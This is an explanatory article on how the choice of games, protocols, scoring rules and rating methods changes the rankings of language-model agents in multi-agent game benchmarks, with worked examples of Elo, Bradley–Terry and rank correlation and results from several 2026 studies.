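# How the choice of evaluation tasks changes the ranking of language-model agents in multi-agent games

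## How a game benchmark turns play into a ranking

Researchers often rank language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by having them play games with and against one another. The ranking can depend on which games the researchers choose. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten models on 22 games. In the games with secret teams, Google's Gemma3-27B came third and the much smaller Gemma3-4B came eighth. In bluffing games such as Liar's Dice, the smaller model came third and the larger one came last. To judge whether such a reversal is real, readers need to know how a benchmark turns the moves of a game into a ranking.

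### Agents, games and protocols

The competitor in such a test is an agent, which is a language model together with its scaffold, the code and prompts (written instructions) that let it observe the game, remember earlier moves and act. The same model can rank very differently with different scaffolds. *GameBench* (Costarelli, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 with and without a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning before each move. In a game called Sea Battle, GPT-4 was the best of the language-model agents with the prompt and the worst without it.

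A game is a set of rules that determines what each player sees, which moves are allowed and what payoff each player receives at the end. One complete play is called an episode. Many games also assign roles, each with its own information and goal. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves who know one another's identities and try to survive a daily vote, while the villagers try to identify them and vote them out.

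An agent's co-players are all the other players in a game, including its teammates. The human player in GameBench lost only two matches, both in the word-guessing game Codenames with a friend as partner. Costarelli and colleagues suspect that the agents found it easier to work with their teammates than the human did, because each agent and its teammate ran on the same model. This guess is based on three matches, but it is reasonable.

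The evaluation protocol is everything the evaluator fixes besides the game: the co-players, the roles, the prompts, the number of episodes, the scoring and the method for combining results. Small choices in the protocol can change a ranking. In *GTBench*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran 50 matches for each pairing and had each agent move first in 25 of them, because the player who starts has an advantage in games such as Tic-Tac-Toe. Without that rule, an agent could rank higher just because it started more often.

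Games also differ in how much the players' interests align. Tic-Tac-Toe is zero-sum, meaning that one player's win is the other's loss. In a cooperative game, the players win or lose together, as the clue-giver and guesser on a Codenames team do, although the two teams compete. The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In each round, two players each choose to stay silent or testify against the other. Whatever the other does, each player gains by testifying, but both do better if both stay silent than if both testify.

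What playing well means is much less obvious in the last case. Duan and colleagues divide the difference between the two players' total rewards by the sum of those rewards, while He and colleagues record only which player scored higher. On either measure, two agents that betray each other in every round tie, as do two agents that always cooperate.

### Why evaluators turned to games

Most tests of language models are fixed lists of questions with known answers, and they become less useful over time. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the post that launched Kaggle Game Arena in August 2025, gives two reasons. Once models score close to 100%, the test no longer separates them. And a model that learned from internet text may remember answers it has already seen. Asking people to vote for the better of two replies avoids both problems, but the results then depend on the voters'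 tastes. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the same platform, says that voters favor long answers and flattery, and that language models acting as judges do too. In a game, the rules determine who won, and the test gets harder as the opponents improve.

Games only partly solve the problem of leaked answers, because the internet is full of advice on chess and poker. Costarelli and colleagues therefore left out any game with a published strategy guide or a forum about getting better at it. GPT-4 had still learned the rules of their nine games, and the researchers could not establish whether its training text had included strategy guides.

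Earlier tests of language models in games mostly used one game at a time, such as Diplomacy, Werewolf, the related game Avalon, or some form of bargaining. Each study used its own models and protocol, so the results were hard to compare, and Duan and colleagues objected that one or two games are weak evidence of general ability. Suites of games followed in 2024. GTBench had ten familiar games, among them Connect-4, a blind auction and Liar's Dice. *LLMArena* (2024) came out in the same month, and GameBench, which deliberately used obscure games, came out a few months later. The models of that time almost always lost to a simple search program in the GTBench games without chance or hidden information, and none matched the human player overall in GameBench.

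From 2025 on, arenas appeared alongside the suites. An arena is a standing platform where new agents can enter and the rankings change as results arrive. *TextArena* (2025) offers more than 57 text games, some of them for a single player. Models can play online against other models and people, and their ratings update live. *TextArena* warns that its preliminary rankings reflect how well a model understands the rules and the required format as well as how well it plays. Kaggle Game Arena opened with a chess exhibition and has since added poker and Werewolf. *MINDGAMES* (2026) runs on TextArena's software and grew out of a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Its four environments test how agents handle hidden information, cooperation and deception.

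### From one episode to a rating

Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, play a trading game and finish with 40, 35, 35 and 20 pieces of gold. The protocol of He and colleagues compares every pair of agents and gives the win to the one with the higher score, so this episode produces six results. A beats the other three, B and C both beat D, and B and C tie, which counts as half a win for each. The size of the lead is ignored, so A's 5-gold lead over B counts as much as its 20-gold lead over D.

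The simplest summary of the results is a win rate, the share of comparisons an agent won. But a win rate overstates the skill of an agent that faced weak opponents. For this reason, *LLMArena* argues for ratings, which give more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one.

The best-known rating system is the one that Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised for chess. Each player has a number R, and the difference between two numbers predicts the result. When A meets B, A's expected score is

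E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 comes to 0.64. A should thus take about 64% of the available points. A lead of 200 means 76%, and a lead of 400 means 91%.

Elo's original procedure updates ratings after each match. A player's new rating is the old one plus K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. The final ratings therefore depend on the order of the matches. For example, if A and B both start at 1000 with K at 32 and each wins once, whoever wins second finishes ahead. If A wins first, the ratings become 1016 and 984. B then gains slightly more for winning the second match than A did for winning the first, because B is now the lower-rated player, and finishes about three points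 ahead.

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, uses the same curve but fits all the results at once. For any proposed set of ratings, the curve gives the probability of each recorded result. Multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole record, and a computer searches for the ratings that make it as large as possible. If A and B have one win each, they get equal ratings, whichever win came first. If A had won three matches out of four, its rating would be 191 points above B's, the gap at which A's expected score is 75%.

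Costarelli and colleagues prefer Bradley–Terry because it assumes a fixed strength, which suits a language model that does not change between matches better than a person who is learning. It also lets them compare agents that never met. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested both Bradley–Terry and Elo on 244,978 human votes between the answers of 57 chatbots. When one model usually beat a second and the second usually beat a third, Bradley–Terry ranked the three in that order 77% of the time and Elo 68%. But Elo predicted unseen votes better, scoring 0.90 against 0.82 on a scale that runs to 1. On a smaller set of votes, in which every model had nearly the same number of match-ups, the two methods predicted equally well. The data are votes, not games, but the same trade-off probably applies to arenas, where old agents have played far more matches than new ones.

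Neither method can represent a cycle, such as A always beating B, B always beating C and C always beating A. If each pair plays the same number of games, a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same rating and wrongly predicts an even match for every pair.

The last step, sorting the ratings, loses information too. In the chess results of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, the top three ratings were 1325, 1297 and 1009. Under the rating formula, the leader is expected to score 54% against the runner-up, and the runner-up 84% against the agent in third place. The ranks 1, 2 and 3 don't show that the second gap is much larger. Only rating differences within the same table are meaningful, because tables can use different reference points. This chess table sets its lowest agent to 0, while He and colleagues set their average to 1000.

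### Measuring how far two rankings agree

If one game ranks four agents A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, B, D, C, the two orders can be compared with either of two common measures of rank correlation. Both measures give 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly opposite ones.

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. Four agents make six pairs, of which five (AB, AC, AD, BC and BD) are in the same order in both rankings and one (CD) is not. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which here is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A tau of 0.67 therefore means that one pair in six has changed order.

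Spearman's rho works with places. For each agent one takes the difference d between its two ranks, squares it and adds up the squares. With n agents and no ties,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here A and B have not moved, while C and D have each moved one place. The squared moves sum to 2, so rho is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Because the moves are squared, one agent that moves a long way lowers rho more than several that each move a little. Rho and tau are on different scales, so a rho of 0.8 in one study and a tau of 0.67 in another may describe the same amount of agreement.

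Rho also measures how much the choice of rating method changes a ranking. On the chatbot votes, Daynauth and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between the Elo order and the Bradley–Terry order. The two orders are close, but with 57 models there is still room for many swaps. A high correlation also does not guarantee that both orders have the same winner. The orders B, A, C, D and A, B, D, C correlate equally well with A, B, C, D, but only the first has a different winner.

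### Telling a reversal from noise

Two equally strong agents will hardly ever finish with identical ratings, and their order may well flip if they play again. A ranking reversal is a change in two agents' order that occurs when the games or the protocol change and is larger than chance would explain.

Evaluators usually judge whether luck could explain a gap between two agents' ratings by using the bootstrap method to compute confidence intervals. The evaluator draws at random from the recorded results, allowing repeats, until the new set is the same size as the original, then fits the ratings again. Repeating this a thousand times gives each agent a thousand ratings, and the middle 95% of them form its interval. If two agents' intervals do not overlap, luck in the episodes is unlikely to explain the gap. Because this test is strict, a slight overlap shows only that the data have not clearly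 separated the agents, not that they are equal.

The two Gemma models show both cases. These are their ratings from He and colleagues, with 95% intervals:

| Agent | Secret-team games | Bluffing games | Economic games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 1053 (1038 to 1068) | 954 (935 to 972) | 1011 (971 to 1052) |
| Gemma3-4B | 903 (888 to 918) | 1019 (998 to 1040) | 1000 (959 to 1039) |

The larger model ranks above the smaller one in the secret-team games and below it in the bluffing games. The two models' intervals don't overlap in either group, so this is a reversal. The larger model also leads by 11 points in the economic games (bargaining and card trading), but there the intervals overlap almost completely. That lead could easily be luck, so the change in order between the bluffing and economic games is not evidence of a reversal.

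The intervals may be a little too narrow. He and colleagues resample single pairwise results, but several of these can come from the same episode and be affected by the same chance events. For this reason, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues resample whole episodes for poker. The reversal between the Gemma models still looks safe, since it would hold even if the intervals were 50% wider. Neither resampling method accounts for the choice of games, so the intervals do not show how the bluffing ratings, which are based on four games, would change with four different ones.

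## Rankings that change with the game

The two Gemma models changed places in the 22-game tournament by He and colleagues, which ran 4,588 episodes under a single protocol. Three of the ten models were OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The other seven came from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen series. Their names end with their size in billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. None of the ten was a leading model in 2026, so the results mostly describe small and mid-range models.

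The games fall into five families. In the six normal-form games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Rock-Paper-Scissors, players choose at the same time from a short list of moves each round. In the four economic games, players divide, invest or trade resources. In the four bluffing games, each player has something private to lie about, such as cards or dice. In the six secret-team games, such as Werewolf, a hidden minority plays against the majority. In the two social strategy games, nothing is hidden, and players form alliances to vote one another out.

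Every model played every game in every role, and never against itself. In the team games one model filled all the seats on a side, and each pair of models met equally often with the sides swapped. Each model played 54 episodes of most games. For the ratings, He and colleagues left out four games about cooperation and coordination and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the other 18.

### The order in each family

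Over the 18 rated games, GPT-5-mini came first and GPT-4o second, and the smallest models came last. The 95% intervals separate 38 of the 45 pairs of models, so most of this order is solid. But it is a poor guide to three of the five families. These are the ranks, with the number of rated games in brackets:

| Model | All (18) | Secret-team (6) | Social strategy (2) | Bluffing (4) | Normal-form (4) | Economic (2) |
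|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemma3-27B | 4 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemma3-12B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Gemma3-4B | 7 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 2 |

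GPT-5-mini leads every family. Below it, the order changes a lot. Spearman's rho between the families comes out as follows:

| | Social strategy | Bluffing | Normal-form | Economic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret-team | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Social strategy | | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Bluffing | | | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Normal-form | | | | 0.27 |

With only ten models, rho must reach about 0.65 to be unlikely to result from chance, and only the correlation between secret-team and social strategy games is that high. The models' ranking at bluffing is a poor predictor of their ranking at trading.

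Noise alone can also make two rankings disagree, but the rankings for bluffing, normal-form games and economic games differ from the overall ranking by more than noise explains. He and colleagues split each family's episodes at random into two halves, ranked the models on each half and used the agreement between the two rankings to estimate the reliability of the family's full ranking. For bluffing, the reliability is 0.90. If the true bluffing order were the same as the overall order, the bluffing and overall rankings should correlate at about the square root of that, or 0.95, but they correlate at 0.47. The expected correlation is 0.94 for the normal-form games and 0.82 for the economic games, while the actual correlations are 0.55 and 0.04.

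It is harder to say which pairs of models truly reversed. Judged by non-overlapping intervals, six pairs reverse between the secret-team and bluffing games. In all six, Gemma3-4B or Qwen3-1.7B overtakes a larger model in the bluffing games. Five pairs reverse between the secret-team and normal-form games, and three of those involve Gemma3-12B, which drops to last place in the normal-form games.

The economic games separate GPT-5-mini from the other nine models, but those nine lie within 64 points of one another and their intervals all overlap. Qwen3-1.7B's second place in these games is therefore no evidence that it trades or bargains better than GPT-4o. The economic ranking as a whole differs from the overall ranking, but the results don't establish any single reversal.

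### How the weakest model wins

Qwen3-1.7B ranks last overall but first in three games: Sheriff of Nottingham, Insider and the Minority Game. These first places are probably not due to chance, because rankings within a single game are fairly stable. In 17 of the 18 games, a ranking from resampled results typically correlates with the original at 0.90 or more, although the order at the top could still change where scores are close. The records of play suggest how a weak model could finish first.

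In Sheriff, merchants bring bags of goods past a player acting as sheriff, who decides whether to inspect them. A bag may hold contraband, and the merchant may offer a bribe. Bags that came with a bribe held contraband 85% of the time, against 29% for the rest, but GPT-5-mini inspected only 20% of the bribed bags. Taking the bribe pays the sheriff more on average than inspecting (3.96 gold against 3.16), but the game ranks players by gold, and a smuggler who gets through gains about 5 gold relative to the sheriff. Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84% of bribed bags and 79% of the others. Since bribes barely changed how often it inspected, it seems to have had a general habit of inspecting that happened to suit the scoring.

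Qwen3-1.7B's win in Insider is odder. In this game, a group tries to find a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions, while one player, the insider, already knows the word and has to steer the group without being noticed. Everyone loses if nobody finds the word; otherwise, the group tries to name the insider. Only 16% of the questions from Qwen3-1.7B's players got a yes, against 39% to 71% for the other models. Because the group made so little progress, the insider usually had to say the word itself, which revealed its role. Qwen3-1.7B's players caught the insider in 76% of the games in which someone found the word, compared with 26% for GPT-5-mini's players, who worked the word out together.

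In the Minority Game, five players each pick an option, and those who made the less popular choice win. Choosing at random is an equilibrium, meaning that when everyone else does so, no player can do better by playing differently. This leaves little skill for a rating to measure, a problem that affects the normal-form games more widely. When He and colleagues added a player that picks legal moves at random, the median model rated 205 points above it in the secret-team games but only 10 points above it in the normal-form games, where Gemma3-12B rated 97 points below it. A high rank in the normal-form games is therefore a much smaller achievement than a high rank in Werewolf.

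Stronger models can also lose by maximizing their own score when the goal is to beat an opponent. In Bargaining, two players propose ways to split ten tokens, a rejected proposal gives both nothing, and whoever has more tokens after ten rounds wins. Accepting less than half adds to a player's tokens but gives its opponent more, so an agent trying to win should refuse. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of such offers and won 56% of its games, while GPT-4o accepted 22% and won 76%. Each model played 54 games, and the likely ranges for their win rates overlap slightly, so this reversal between the top two models is plausible but unproven. GPT-5-mini still leads the economic family because of Bohnanza, a card-trading game in which it finished with an average of 2.07 coins, compared with 1.22 for the next best model.

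### One rating for two roles

Even a rating for a single game can mix two abilities. In Resistance, players take turns proposing teams for missions, and hidden spies try to get onto the teams and sabotage them. He and colleagues rated each side separately. GPT-5-mini had the highest rating of the ten models on the Resistance side (1296) but was only in the middle of the ranking as a spy (1076). Qwen2.5-3B was also in the middle as a spy (1050) but had the lowest rating on the Resistance side (603). Each rating comes from about 27 episodes, so the 26-point difference between the two models as spies is not meaningful, but the 693-point difference on the Resistance side is far too large to dismiss.

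Their moves explain the gap. When GPT-5-mini led the Resistance, 43% of the teams it proposed included a spy, compared with 78% for Qwen2.5-3B and 79% for teams drawn at random. Qwen2.5-3B also voted for 22% of the teams that included a spy but only 7% of those that did not, when it should have favored teams without spies.

Some of the difference between roles comes from the game itself. In Chameleon, when every player moves at random, the lone Chameleon has a 200-point advantage over the players trying to catch it. Resistance is balanced under random play, so its role gaps come from the models. In Undercover, where a minority receives a slightly different secret word and has to blend in, ratings range from 815 to 1521 on the majority side but only from 781 to 995 on the minority side. A ranking of Undercover players therefore depends mostly on how well they catch impostors and much less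 on how well they deceive.

### What supports the overall order

The overall ranking still changes little when the games are weighted differently. The secret-team games supply 43% of the rated episodes, but when He and colleagues gave each of the five families equal weight, the new ranking correlated with the original at 0.96. A ranking based on a random fifth of the episodes correlated with the original at 0.94, and rating each model separately against strong, middling and weak opponents moved its rating by only 8 points on average.

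The equal-weight result is weaker support than it looks, because averaging ratings gives the most influence to the game family with the widest spread, even when every family has the same weight. Ratings in the secret-team games run from 857 to 1139, whereas nine of the ten economic ratings fall within a 64-point range, so a model can lose far more points in Werewolf than it can make up in Bargaining.

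The secret-team ratings also correlate with scores on two tests that don't involve games, at 0.81 with MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions on many subjects, and at 0.90 with ToMBench, a set of questions about what characters in a story know and believe. The correlations are 0.56 and 0.38 for the normal-form ratings, and −0.05 and −0.09 for the economic ratings. He and colleagues suggest that current training improves general reasoning, and reasoning about other minds, more than it improves strategic choice. That may be right, but part of the drop must be noise, because the economic games do little to separate most of the models.

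Another reason is that the secret-team games depend on conversation. He and colleagues replayed 270 episodes of Werewolf from the same starting positions, but without the discussion phase. GPT-5-mini's win rate as the villagers fell from 96% to 30%, and the gap between the best and worst ratings shrank from 725 points to 232. Giving each player a private turn to reason instead of the discussion did not help, so the advantage came from what the players told one another. Larger models tend to be better at following an argument and sharing evidence, which would explain why these games rank the models much as general tests do.

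However, winning is a poor guide to whether a model recognizes when sharing private information is inappropriate. The overall ratings correlate at only 0.17 with ConfAIde and 0.28 with PrivacyLens, two tests of this ability. When He and colleagues instead counted how often a model kept the secret word out of its clues in Chameleon, the correlation with PrivacyLens was 0.76. The same game can therefore rank models differently depending on whether the evaluator counts wins or how often models reveal the secret word.

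### Chess, poker and Werewolf

Kaggle Game Arena compares stronger models. For its technical report, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used three games to test eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek that were available in February 2026.

In chess, each pair of models played 40 games, and each model played white in half of them. The agents received the position and all previous moves as text, without a list of legal moves. An agent that failed four times in a row to give a legal move lost the game.

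Each pair of agents played 20,000 hands of two-player Texas Hold'em. To reduce the effect of luck, they played every 100-hand sequence twice, swapping cards the second time. Agents could see all the earlier hands in a sequence, including their opponent's cards, and adapt to the opponent's style. The score is the average number of big blinds won per 100 hands, where the big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before the cards are dealt.

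Each game of Werewolf had eight players: two werewolves, four ordinary villagers, a seer who can learn one player's role each night, and a doctor who can protect one player each night. The models played 31,472 games. Because the chance of winning depends on the role, the rating compares models' win rates in the same role and gives more weight to the roles that best distinguish between models.

These are the resulting ranks. A dash means that there is no result for that model.

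| Model | Chess | Poker | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| o3 | 3 | 2 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11 | 7 | – |

Google announced the chess and Werewolf results on February 2, 2026, two days before the full poker ranking was due. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both games, as the table confirms. Gemini's lead did not extend to poker, where Gemini 3 Pro came eighth out of ten and lost 15 big blinds per 100 hands, while GPT-5.2 won 47.

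Among the eight models that played all three games, the chess and poker rankings are almost uncorrelated (0.02). The correlation is 0.21 between poker and Werewolf, and 0.62 between chess and Werewolf. Of the 28 pairs of models, 13 change order between chess and poker, and in ten of those the intervals are clearly separated in both games. For example, Gemini 3 Pro is far ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 in chess (1325 against 236) but clearly behind it in poker. The chess and Werewolf rankings also differ, mainly because both Claude models rank below GPT-5-mini and the two Grok models in chess but above them in Werewolf.

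Other differences in the table are too small to be meaningful, such as Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Gemini 3 Flash in chess, which is well within the error. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues started the chess games from 20 popular openings, Flash finished 10 points ahead, and the other nine models kept the same order. Switching from chess to poker, by contrast, rearranged the ranking completely.

Records of the chess games show that the models played about equally well in the opening but differed more in the middle of the game, when positions become less familiar. The weaker models also began to attempt illegal moves then. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five retries per game, while the Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2. This suggests that the chess ranking partly measures whether a model can keep track of a board it knows only from text.

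In two-player poker, players must make forced bets every hand, so they lose chips while waiting for good cards. After posting the big blind and facing a raise, Gemini 3 Pro folded 44% of the time, more than any other model, and re-raised only 6% of the time. GPT-5.2 folded 8% of the time in the same situation. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think Gemini's caution probably explains much of its loss. But GPT-5-mini raised with 98% of its hands when it acted first and lost more than any other model, so good betting later in the hand must matter too.

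Grok 4 placed third in poker even though it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Its score came from very large wins over weak players, such as GPT-5-mini, against which it won 90% of its matches. It would have placed lower if models were ranked by the number of opponents they beat.

The Werewolf ranking does not seem to depend on the unusual rating method, because Elo ratings put the eight models in the same order. The rules are a possible source of bias. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that the villagers won too often under the standard rules, so they adjusted the rules until the villagers' win rate fell from 73% to 57%. Gemini 3 Pro played every seat in these trial games. Trials with another model might have led to different rules, though there is no evidence that using Gemini for the trials helped it.

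GPT-5-mini ranks first among the ten models that He and colleagues tested in secret-team games, which include Werewolf, but last of eight in Game Arena's Werewolf. This is not a ranking reversal, because its rivals were mostly small models in the first study and the best models that five companies offered in the second. It could have played equally well in both.

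## How much of the ranking survives a change of games

In two studies from 2026, agents ranked in roughly the same order across most of the games, and most of the changes were between agents of similar strength. The chess, poker and bluffing results therefore don't mean that every game produces its own ranking.

### Fifty generated card games

Testing agents on a fixed list of games cannot show how they would rank on a different list. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a program that generates new two-player, zero-sum betting games with hidden cards, similar to simple forms of poker. The program randomly chooses the deck, the hand size, the order of betting and extras such as auctions and card swaps. In one game, each player gets three cards from a deck of eight and puts 3 of their 10 chips into the pot. Between two rounds of betting, each player may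 peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% risk of having to pay another chip. The higher total wins, but a pair of jacks adds 3 points and each king subtracts 3.

The program tried 12,351 games and kept 2,000, rejecting those that ran too long or favored one seat. Shadarevian and colleagues picked 50 of these, choosing each to be as different as possible from the ones already picked. To describe the games, they had simple programs play them and measured five kinds of complexity:

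- State space is the number of different situations a player can face.
- Temporal contingency is how much the best action depends on the unseen cards and on later play.
- Opponent dependence is how much the best action depends on who the opponent is.
- Private information is how much a player gains by taking its own cards into account when planning.
- Precision is how much a small departure from the best action costs.

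Nine language models played in the tournament in April and May 2026, and three more joined in September. The tournament had 40,412 matches of one deal each. Models played every deal twice, once from each seat, with no memory of earlier deals. The ratings come from a single fit to all the results, as in the Bradley–Terry model, but the fit predicts the chip margin instead of the chance of winning.

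OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with a rating of +0.72 chips per game, followed by GPT-5.4 (+0.64), Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro (both +0.63). These four are too close to rank against each other. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came last at −2.56, two chips below the next weakest model. The September models met only three to five opponents each, so their ratings are the least certain.

### Four tests of stability

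The easiest test is to remove one game, refit the ratings on the other 49 and compare the new order with the old one. Shadarevian and colleagues did this for each game in turn and found a mean Kendall's tau of 0.956, which means that on average only one or two of the 66 pairs among the twelve models swapped order. At most four pairs swapped, and no model moved more than three places. But this test is easy to pass because the two rankings share 49 games, so it shows little more than that no single game decides the order.

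Refitting on a random subset of the games is harder to pass. Shadarevian and colleagues drew 1,000 subsets of each size and computed Spearman's rho with the full ranking:

| Games in the subset | Median rho | Rho exceeded by 95% of subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 25 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

Five or twelve games are usually enough to recover most of the order, but an unlucky choice of five can give a noticeably different ranking. This matters for benchmarks such as MINDGAMES, which has only four environments.

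Neither test shows what happens in new games, because a subset is still part of the full set. Shadarevian and colleagues therefore generated ten new games, predicted each model's strength in them from the original 50, and fixed the predictions before any match. Across 440 matches between ten models, the predicted and actual orders correlated at 0.96. No model could have memorized these games, so the ranking must reflect something that carries over to new games of the same kind.

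The last test splits the variation in models' strength across games into two parts. The model effect is the variance of the models' average strengths, which is 0.76. The model-by-game interaction is how much stronger or weaker a model is in a particular game than its own average. These differences have a variance of 0.48, but luck in the deals accounts for 0.22 of that, which leaves 0.26. The interaction is therefore 0.34 times the model effect, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.54.

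A game's difficulty does not affect this comparison. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) explains, in a similar analysis of agent leaderboards, that a hard task lowers every model's score, so its difficulty cancels out when two models do the same tasks. Only effects that differ between models can change their order.

The ratio also shows why it helps to use many games. If r is the ratio and two benchmarks each average n different games drawn from the same generator, the strengths they measure should correlate at about

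1 / (1 + r/n)

if there is no luck in the matches. With r at 0.34, two single games should correlate at 0.75, and two sets of 12 games at 0.97. The game-specific advantages largely cancel out in the average, while the general differences remain.

However, much of the model effect comes from Llama. Without Llama, the ratio rises to 0.65, and the expected correlation between two single games falls to 0.61. The interval for this ratio runs from 0.14 to 1.31, so among the other eleven models, the interaction could be much smaller than the model effect or larger than it.

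On the other hand, the ratio overstates how often models change places. If every gap between models doubled in a hard game, their order would stay the same, but the calculation would count the wider gaps as interaction. The gap between the best and worst models does widen, from 1.8 chips in the third of games with the least temporal contingency to 5.0 chips in the third with the most. The ranking differs from the overall one by more than sampling noise in only five of the 50 games, and the main change in those five is that the gaps shrink.

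Changing the scoring rule alters the ranking more than most changes of games do. When Shadarevian and colleagues ranked the models by wins instead of chips, the new order correlated with the original at only 0.77, lower than for 95% of the random subsets of 12 games. Ranking by wins favors models that win often but by small amounts. The models were told to maximize chips, so chips are the fairer measure.

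### Six games of other kinds

Fifty games from one generator have a lot in common, however different their details. Shadarevian and colleagues therefore built six games of other kinds. Three are card games: Hidden Agenda, with secret objectives; Market Salad, about drafting cards; and Declare Race, about timing and bluffing. The others are a board game with hidden areas, a market in which firms compete repeatedly, and a contract negotiation. The market and the negotiation are not zero-sum. These are the ranks of the ten models that played all six:

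| Model | 50 games | Hidden Agenda | Market Salad | Declare Race | Board game | Market | Negotiation | Six pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
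| Gemma 4 31B | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

Results from each game alone correlate with the 50-game ranking at between 0.66 (Market Salad) and 0.88 (Hidden Agenda), but the average of all six games correlates at 0.95. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, ranges from first in the board game to eighth in Hidden Agenda, yet its pooled rank is fifth, the same as in the 50 games. Some of this variation is probably luck, because each model played only about seven pairs of deals in each game. Averaging reduces the effects of both luck and real differences between games.

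In the table, pairs with one model from the top five and one from the bottom five are out of order in 12 of 150 comparisons (8%). Pairs within the top five are out of order in 23 of 60 (38%), where random ordering would give 50%. The 50-game ranking is therefore a good guide to whether a model belongs near the top, but it poorly predicts which of the top five will win a particular game.

One reason is that the best models play the easier games almost perfectly, so their order in those games is mostly luck. Shadarevian and colleagues computed equilibrium strategies for 27 of the 50 games. Such a strategy cannot lose on average when it plays both seats. Five leading models broke even against these strategies, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal.

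### Is there a general ability?

A stable order across games could simply reflect general ability. Outside games, there is strong evidence that language models differ mainly along one dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis, a method for finding hidden quantities behind correlated scores, to the results of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. That share probably depends on including models of very different strength, just as the model effect in the card games depends on Llama.

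Shadarevian and colleagues tested whether general ability explains their ranking by comparing it with LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbot answers. The LMArena ranking has a correlation of 0.72 with the pooled ranking from the six new games, compared with 0.95 for the 50-game ranking. When they control for LMArena, the correlation between the 50 games and the six new ones is 0.90, but with only ten models the interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00. The card games therefore seem to measure a skill that carries over to other games and that LMArena partly misses. For example, GPT-6 Astra does better in both sets of games than its LMArena rank suggests, and Claude Fable 5.1 does worse.

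This skill has been shown only in two-player games that did not require cooperation or let a model learn about an opponent over several deals.

### Ten board games

Games with more players and much longer matches give a similar result. In *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on ten commercial board games, including Splendor, Carcassonne and Ark Nova. In Eurogames, players invest over many turns, compete for shared resources and can score points in several ways. Players in this arena could not talk or negotiate.

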